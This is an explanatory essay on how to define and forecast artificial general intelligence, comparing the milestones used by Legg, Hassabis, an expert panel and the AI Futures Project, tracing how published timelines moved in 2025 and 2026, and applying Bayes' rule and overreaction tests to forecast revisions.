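# Should the pace of AI progress change forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive?

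## What is being forecast when people forecast AGI?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or beats capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Governments, investors and AI laboratories plan around forecasts of when one will arrive, called timelines. These forecasts come from surveys of researchers, prediction markets, extrapolations of computing power and a few small research groups, and they range from 2027 to the next century. They vary partly because people began using the term for a kind of machine before anyone had defined it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had suggested the term to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a name for a field of study, the old ambition of building machines that can do many different things, but people online soon began asking when "AGI" would arrive. Legg tells this story in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane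 Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, and concedes that an early definition would have helped.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Observers disagreed about what this meant for AGI. Elon Musk said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still cannot fully master driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that AI had now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field (Hindustan Times, *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*).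 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that if AGI had arrived, Alpöge would not have needed to guide the work.

These people mostly agree about what happened in November, but they judge it by different standards. Wang looks at the hardest problem solved, LeCun includes driving and robotics, and Marcus wants the machine to manage without a human guide. An AI could meet Wang's standard in 2026 and LeCun's in 2045 without either of them having made a factual mistake. There is also an empirical dispute. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But that dispute is hard to identify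 until each side has said what it is forecasting.

### What the definitions require

Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI. One, "minimal AGI", is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. To test for it, Legg would first give the AI a set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know how well people typically do. Failing any one of them disqualifies the AI. If it passes them all, a team with full access to the system's insides spends a month or two looking for any cognitive thing that people can typically do and the AI cannot. If the team finds none, the AI counts as minimal AGI.

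Minimal AGI requires only what a typical person can do, but across an extremely wide range of tasks. An AI that proves famous theorems would still fail if it could not learn a new job over several months or count the lines that meet at one point of a diagram. Legg named both as weaknesses of the systems of December 2025. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including extraordinary feats such as inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Only full AGI requires new scientific theories, because the typical person doesn't produce any. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

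Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has used the unqualified term "AGI" for something stricter still. In remarks from January 2026, quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he required every human cognitive capability and physical skill as well. Solving a conjecture would not be enough; the system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture or something like general relativity. By that standard, the Riemann proof does little to establish AGI. Hassabis paired this strict definition with a forecast of five to ten years, but by October he was saying 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports. Marcus accepts the January definition and expected no AGI this decade.

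*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the definition of AGI used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor, so where a firm pays a person $60 an hour, the AI may cost up to $300. A system fails the test if it falls short in even one of these occupations, or if the laboratory that built it doesn't make it commercially available. The panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree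 that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it arrives if people disagree about whether it qualifies.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which it expects earlier. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Even then, human engineers might be well worth having alongside the AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to research. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

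The group's more general milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's charts label it "AGI", while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, classifies it as "superintelligence". Two people can therefore forecast the same machine for the same year and appear to disagree about whether AGI or superintelligence comes next.

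The most distant target, "full automation of labor", comes from surveys of AI researchers and covers every occupation, including physical ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, compares two medians from a 2023 survey: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That is probably not a full explanation, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task could also do every job. If the respondents were thinking about what machines could do, rather than what firms would buy, the two medians should be close. Sarma and colleagues also cite the gap as an example of a framing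 effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer, and this seems the safer explanation for much of it.

A single careful forecaster can still give dates decades apart for these targets without any inconsistency. Here is an invented one:

| Milestone | Median year | This forecaster's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2028 | Programs come with tests, so AI gets quick feedback on its coding |
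| Legg's minimal AGI | 2030 | A few ordinary weaknesses, such as learning on the job, take longer to fix |
| Top-expert-level AI | 2032 | Typical competence at everything is still well short of the best lawyer or physicist |
| The expert panel's AGI | 2036 | Prices have to fall, a company has to release the system, and most panelists have to be persuaded |
| Full automation of labor | 2065 | Robots have to master every physical job and then compete on price |

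The first two rows could easily be reversed, since an AI might replace programmers while failing at diagrams, or the reverse. The last row follows Legg's reasoning in the Google DeepMind interview that robots will not be ready to do a plumber's work when AI matches people cognitively, and that after that it will take quite a while before they are cheaper than a plumber. Legg also says that people who put AGI 15 or 20 years away are often using another definition, and that he sometimes agrees with what they think will happen.

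Even under a single definition of AGI, people can disagree about whether it has arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. After it released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. Legg doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

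### A timeline is a spread of probability

"AGI in 2034" is shorthand. What a forecaster actually has, or ought to have, is a probability for each stretch of years, plus some probability that AGI comes very late or never. The usual summary is the median year, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. (An average would not work: if there is any chance at all of "never", the average waiting time is infinite.) Suppose a forecaster revises a timeline as follows, with invented numbers:

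| AGI arrives by the end of | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 25% |
| 2034 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 80% | 80% |

The median is 2034 in both columns, so a newspaper that prints only medians would report no change. But the chance of arrival by 2028 rose from 10% to 25%, while the chance of arrival from 2029 to 2034 fell from 40% to 25%. This is a large revision for a government deciding whether to have safeguards ready by 2028.

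Something similar may be happening with real forecasts that look static. In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with that figure, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. We can't tell from that figure alone whether Legg's probability for 2027 rose in the meantime.

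Medians also move as years pass without AGI. If 2028 ends without it, both columns lose their early years and the forecaster has to rescale the remaining probabilities. Assuming an even spread between 2034 and 2050, the old forecast's median moves to about 2037 and the new one's to about 2041. The new forecast gave early arrival more probability but now has the later median, even though the forecaster's opinion about AI hasn't changed since making it.

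Published medians are sometimes conditional, and the condition is easily lost in retelling. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are approximate because each figure is a median across panelists, and medians do not multiply exactly. The experts therefore give AGI an even chance of arriving by sometime in the late 2050s, not by 2050.

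### Reference classes and base rates

Before looking at the details of a case, a forecaster can ask how similar cases turned out. The past cases judged similar form the reference class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate. If 3 of 60 past predictions of a technological upheaval came true on schedule, the base rate is 5%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about the sixty-first would start from that figure. Legg describes roughly this habit in the interview, saying that predictions of something enormous usually fizzle out, so ignoring most of them is sensible. Legg adds that some have real fundamentals behind them and deserve attention.

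Every event belongs to many reference classes, and the choice among them can largely determine the forecast. Marcus likens the Riemann proof to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a spectacular result from special-purpose methods that led to little else. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that may go further. No class fits AGI itself well, since nothing like it has happened before, and for that reason Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies to be of limited value.

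### Progress, arrival and what comes after

Arguments about AGI often conflate how fast AI is improving, when AGI will arrive, and how fast science will move after that. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. AI could improve very quickly on most measures while AGI remains far off, if one missing ability, such as learning continually from experience, requires an idea nobody has had yet. AI could also improve slowly and still meet a modest definition of AGI soon, if it is already close.

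The panelists evidently distinguish between the first two. Their median expert gives even odds that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The same group expects AGI two decades later, even assuming it arrives this century.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. American manufacturing showed sector-wide productivity gains only two to four decades after it began adopting electricity. AI may well spread faster, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right. Science could see similar delays. An AGI might design a better drug trial in an afternoon, but if the trial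 has to follow its patients for five years, the results will still take five years.

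## How have AGI forecasts moved, and why do they still differ by decades?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a guide, and when somebody would be able to afford it. The median estimate was 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040. *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Cotra's explanation that the change came largely from thinking and talking more about the subject, rather than from new AI systems. The writer sees no clear reason why this should have moved the date in the same direction as the general mood, but adds that the mood changed most when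 ChatGPT came out, after Cotra's revision.

AI researchers as a group made a similar revision. In a mid-2022 survey, their median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2060. When Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts repeated the question in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the median was 2047. They published the result in January 2024, and people still quote 2047 as what AI researchers think, though the answers are now more than three years old.

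Members of the forecasting website Metaculus can update their predictions at any time. The site's main AGI question is when a single system will pass a long Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car from the instructions. In 2020, the members' median forecast was about 50 years away, but by December 2024 it was 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's March 2025 review for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

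The table lists these forecasts alongside newer ones. A change within a row reflects a revised opinion, but forecasts in different rows may differ only because their definitions do.

| Forecaster | What is forecast | Date asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020, then 2022 | 2050, then 2040 |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Mid-2022, then October 2023 | 2060, then 2047 |
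| Metaculus community | One system that passes four set tests | 2020, then December 2024 | About 50 years away, then 2031 |
| Expert panel: experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Expert panel: superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | December 2025, then September 2026 | 2028 both times |
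| Hassabis | AGI | December 2025, May 2026, then October 2026 | 5 to 10 years away, about 2030, then 2028 or 2029 (estimates, not stated medians) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Start of 2026, then April 2026 | Late 2029, then mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Start of 2026, then April 2026 | Early 2032, then mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026, then November 2026 | End of 2028, then 2027 |
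| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | Before November 2026, then November 2026 | About 2030, then 2027 |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has moved his AGI dates much less than most forecasters over the longer run. In 2021, he already expected AGI around 2029, while surveys of researchers still pointed to the middle of the century.

### The expert panel's answer

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's late dates deserve the most attention because they are recent and the question is precise. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey's eighth wave from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will recognize AGI before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

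These are forecasts of when a majority of panelists will vote that AGI has arrived. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040, followed by four years of argument between economists and computer scientists over whether it qualifies, should answer 2044. The vote could also come too early. The president of OpenAI was already declaring the AGI era in 2026, and a panel could get carried away in the same way. The other 20% includes futures in which AGI arrives but the panelists never reach a majority, so it is not the chance that there will be no AGI this century.

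The definition is also in doubt. The question uses a 90th-percentile standard, but a footnote to the institute's summary describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard requires more skill but allows some exceptions. The difference probably doesn't matter much for the median, because nobody forecasting 2050 can be precise enough to separate two milestones a few years apart, but anyone quoting the figure should know which definition they are using.

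The panel's first wave, in summer 2025, had no question about AGI, but panelists did estimate how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and they answered the same question again in 2026. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The panel's forecasts moved much less over those nine months than those of professional AI forecasters.

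### The swing of 2025 and 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the predictions of 15 forecasters over time, including the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, a company that sells AI forecasting tools. It includes only forecasters who have published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty. The milestone is AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition only loosely fits some of the forecasters' predictions.

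Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the group moved their dates earlier. Then, during 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The first reversal happened because some forecasters had given considerable probability to very fast progress in 2025, and progress turned out to be only moderately fast. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes reasonable arguments that, by about the time GPT-5 appeared, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was slower than that, though still somewhat above its historical rate, and the paper concludes that AGI before 2029 had become substantially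 less likely.

Lifland's forecast for automated coding moved later, then returned to about the original date. In 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. By the start of 2026, the median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, and by April it was mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project gave more than one reason for the April revisions. New models continued the fast growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of how quickly that length doubles, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also relaxed the requirement for an Automated Coder, from completing tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, still with 80% reliability, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was impressive. Other forecasters can check the faster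 doubling against data, but the relaxed requirement is a judgment about what the milestone involves, and forecasters who weren't impressed by the model would have no reason to adopt it.

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he predicted AGI in five to ten years. He gave "2030 plus or minus a year" in a May 2026 talk quoted by Marcus, and 2028 or 2029 in October. The midpoint fell by about four years in ten months. Tom's Guide reports that he told an interviewer "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Some of the change could come from a different definition, since it's unclear whether the October date still refers to the strict version of AGI from January. Hassabis has also acknowledged using some of the urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

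The Decoder in December 2025 and CNA in September 2026 both reported that Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Keeping the forecast at 50% was a small move toward earlier arrival, because nine months had passed without minimal AGI and less time was left for it to arrive. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, and if arrival was equally likely in each remaining month as long as it hadn't happened, the 50% should have fallen to about 41%. Legg has since reportedly gone to 65%, but that figure is second-hand and may not refer to minimal AGI, so it deserves less weight than the 50%.

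The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027.

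They posted this quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. A more serious weakness is that the METR report was their biggest source of evidence. Because the forecasters all reacted to the same report, their agreement on 2027 is much weaker evidence than if they had reached that date independently. If METR has overestimated the speedup, they will all have moved their forecasts too far.

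This update, the biggest recent change in anyone's published timeline, was a response to evidence about how fast AI companies do their own research. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten days later, so the proof cannot have contributed to the update.

Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and that forecasters should have changed their forecasts when they heard this.

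### Where the remaining gap comes from

The lowest figure in the AI Futures Project's range is a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028. After accounting for the 80%, the median expert on the panel gives only about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognized AGI by 2039. These forecasts appear to disagree widely.

The panelists' forecasts differ from the AI Futures Project's partly because the panelists answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by only a few years over those six months. If the panelists' median moved by as much, it would still be in the 2040s.

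People usually explain the gaps between forecasts by their different definitions of AGI, and for some pairs this works well. The 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers covers every task, including physical ones, so someone who expects robots to lag by 15 years could give that date and still expect AGI in the early 2030s. But the level of skill required can't by itself explain why the panel's date is later than the AI Futures Project's. The project's TED-AI must match or beat the top human experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional. The panel's definition is stricter about breadth, because it requires success in *every* non-physical occupation, while TED-AI needs only "virtually all" tasks. A single occupation that is hard to automate could therefore delay the panel's AGI for years after TED-AI had arrived.

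The Metaculus question is another reason to doubt that definitions fully explain the disagreement. It includes a robotics test, which the panel's definition leaves out, yet its median forecast at the end of 2024 was 2031. Passing a few fixed tests is easier than outperforming professionals across the whole economy, but that difference seems unlikely to account for the full 19-year gap between the two forecasts.

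Assumptions about deployment explain some more of the gap. The panel's AGI has to be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labor. If the first capable system cost 50 times as much as a person and its price fell by two-thirds each year, it would meet that limit after about two years. With another year or two for a company to release it and a few more for the panelists to agree, the panel's date might come five or six years after the system first exists. A 20-year delay would require a serious obstacle to deployment, such as regulators keeping AI out of medicine and law, so that nobody could show it outperforming the professionals there.

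Forecasts also depend on who is asked. FutureSearch includes only people who publish precise forecasts and revise them, and notes that most famous people in AI do neither. Somebody who thinks AGI is 40 years away has little reason to keep updating a forecast, so a list like this probably leans toward early dates. The AI Futures Project is a small group of people who chose to work on the possibility that AGI is near. The panel recruits more widely, from AI science, industry, policy research and economics, and may lean toward later dates if some of its members don't follow AI research closely. Being a specialist doesn't seem to make much difference, though. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave answers to the same question that were only three years apart. On a nearer milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks, the superforecasters' median was 2028 and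 the experts' was 2030, while the general public said 2037.

Some forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The November dates from Lifland and colleagues do, though the group adopted this assumption explicitly only in August 2026. Before then, its members had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for government action, and some assumed there would be none. The panel's question has no such condition, so a panelist who expects governments to slow AI down should give a later date.

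Assuming no slowdown can easily change a forecast's headline. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 30% chance of an intervention large enough to push it past that year. The unconditional chance is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The forecaster could truthfully say that it will probably arrive by then if nobody intervenes, or that it probably won't once the chance of intervention is included.

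A small slowdown has now begun. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

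The AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week delay to one Anthropic training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure that accompanies Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The effect can be this small because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work would continue. The delay may matter a good deal to Anthropic's position in the race, but it may hardly change the date of AGI and would not excuse a failed 2027 forecast.

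Lifland argues for a much longer slowdown, and thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks from AI very small. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so this would probably require an international agreement. If governments made such an agreement and kept to it, AGI could easily arrive a decade later than the conditional forecasts suggest. People who agree completely about the technology could still disagree about how likely this is, because it depends on politics.

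These differences could account for perhaps a decade of the gap between 2027 and 2050, and more for someone who expects a long international pause. The rest seems to be real disagreement about AI. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definitions, model and data, but in April 2026 their median forecasts for the Automated Coder were still two years apart.

Other people doubt the data. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a machine can grade, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. According to Naam, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or the benchmark trend implied. However, METR's report on work inside Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to the opposite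 conclusion.

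## When does a new result justify changing a forecast?

Two forecasters can read the same METR report and correctly change their forecast dates by different amounts, because the right change depends on what each expected beforehand. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of that change.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of Legg's minimal AGI by the end of 2035. The odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. When new evidence comes in,

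new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if minimal AGI is coming by 2035 than if it isn't. With a factor of 2 the odds become 0.86, which is a probability of 46% (0.86 divided by 1.86). With a factor of 1.2 they become 0.51, or 34%. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 lowers the forecast.

We can also calculate the Bayes factor from a change in forecast. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 65% after a piece of news has gone from odds of 1 to odds of 1.86, so the Bayes factor was about 1.9. Other people can then dispute whether the news is really almost twice as likely if minimal AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't. A new model with slightly better benchmark scores almost certainly isn't, because we should see one every few months in either case.

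### Surprise is not enough

Three hypothetical forecasters all start at 30%. In 2025, each wrote down how likely an AI was to prove a famous mathematical conjecture by the end of 2026.

| Forecaster's view in 2025 | Chance of a proof if minimal AGI arrives by 2035 | Chance of a proof if it doesn't | Bayes factor | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably prove one either way | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 33% |
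| A proof needs abilities that are close to general | 30% | 10% | 3 | 56% |
| A proof is very unlikely, and has nothing to do with general ability | 5% | 5% | 1 | 30% |

The middle forecaster should nearly double their AGI forecast. The last forecaster has no reason to change theirs, even though they have the most reason to be surprised by a proof and should revise many of their opinions about mathematics.

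Some mathematicians recorded their views before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In July 2025, Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought that AI couldn't yet do good mathematical research on its own for many of the same reasons that it couldn't do many jobs, such as poor long-term planning and unclear rewards. Someone who held that view should now forecast earlier AGI, though perhaps not much earlier, because the proof could also mean that mathematics never required those abilities as much as Litt supposed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT linked such a proof to AGI more strongly in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, saying that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the hypothesis. If Sutherland meant this seriously, his Bayes factor should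 be large.

A result that a forecaster already expected should change the forecast little. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance and is 90% sure that the length of task AI can complete will keep doubling on schedule this year. If it does, the forecast can rise to at most 0.5/0.9, or 56%, and it reaches that only if AGI by 2035 would have been impossible without the doubling. For someone who was 99% sure, the limit is 50.5%. If the forecaster was certain of the doubling, or thought it equally likely whether or not AGI arrives by 2035, the forecast shouldn't change at all. This is true even when progress is very fast, because the forecaster already took that speed into account. Someone who forecast 2033 by assuming that task length doubles every four months should still forecast 2033 after four months and one doubling.

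The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point in 2023 about people who became much more worried about the risks of AI after trying GPT-4. Their reaction made sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, but anyone who had expected it should have been worried already.

### What if the breakthrough doesn't come?

Suppose a forecaster is at 50%, and thinks there is a 30% chance this year of a breakthrough that would justify going to 65%. What should the forecast be if the year ends without one? Today's 50% has to be the average of the two possible forecasts at the end of the year, weighted by how likely each is:

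0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × x = 50%

This gives x = 43.6%, so the forecast should fall to about 44%. The weighted average has to equal 50% because the 50% is the probability that AGI comes and the breakthrough happens, plus the probability that AGI comes without the breakthrough. If the average were higher than 50%, the forecaster would already have a reason to raise today's forecast.

Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*; textbooks call it the law of total expectation. The essay's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. An onlooker at one trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it reasonable, but Spee had heard both and could see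 that nothing the woman did would have counted in her favor.

AI forecasters can make the same mistake. Someone might treat an impressive new model as a sign that AGI is near, then explain a disappointing one by supposing that the company is holding back its best systems. A skeptic might treat every failure as a sign of a fundamental limit and every success as proof that the task never required intelligence. A good way to guard against both errors is to write down in advance which results would count for and against a forecast.

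In the example, the forecast rises by 15 points if the breakthrough comes and falls by about 6 if it doesn't, but the fall is more than twice as likely. A sensible forecaster can therefore expect to lower the forecast slightly in most years and occasionally raise it sharply. So a long run of small revisions in one direction isn't proof of bad reasoning, though it may be a reason to check whether the forecaster is revising too slowly.

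### Testing a record of forecasts

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test that can often show whether someone changes their mind too much, even when we don't know what the right forecasts would have been. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a series of probabilities. Uncertainty at any moment is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone whose movement exceeds that reduction on average is changing their mind too much.

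In their example, a person watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

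When any forecast changes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). By conservation of expected evidence, the average value of q is p, so the difference averages zero.

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50%, then 35%, then 50%, then 65%. Each change is 0.15, which is 0.0225 when squared, so the total movement is 3 × 0.0225 = 0.0675. The uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.2275, a reduction of 0.0225. The forecaster has moved three times as much as the reduction in uncertainty justifies, which looks like overreaction.

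It is very weak evidence of overreaction, though. A step that starts at 50% adds nothing to the difference, however large or foolish it is, because 2p − 1 = 0. The first and third steps start at 50%, so the entire excess comes from the step from 35% back to 50%, which a rational forecaster could easily have taken. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if someone starts at 50% and follows a question until it resolves, total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and they think the true limit is nearer 1.3. Reaching even 1.3 would take 58 changes of 15 points. They also recommend using their main test, which pools many series, only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 45 series like this one.

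Most AGI forecasts are also hard to test for overreaction because they are published as years rather than probabilities. A change from 60% to 90% is large on a scale that stops at 100%, but a change from 2030 to 2032 could be large or small, depending on how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin show that for an expected value, such as an average arrival date, the test also requires the forecaster's variance. Medians are even harder to test, because they don't have to obey the averaging rule. We therefore can't tell whether anyone overreacted just from the published dates that moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

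### How people change their forecasts in practice

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, presented 500 people with two equally likely possibilities and a single clue, which came in 16 strengths. When the clue justified moving from 50% to 55%, people moved too far. When it justified moving to 80%, they didn't move far enough. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 64%, a Bayes factor of about 1.8. People treated the weakest clues as twice as strong as they were, and the curve fitted to the results implies that people would treat a Bayes factor of 10 as only about 5.

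Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in prices from sports betting and from options on the American stock market. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and a day's news contained little information about it, and too little near the end. AGI forecasts mostly resemble the early period. If forecasters make the same errors, they are probably overreacting to routine model releases and underreacting to the rare result that is much more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off, or the reverse.

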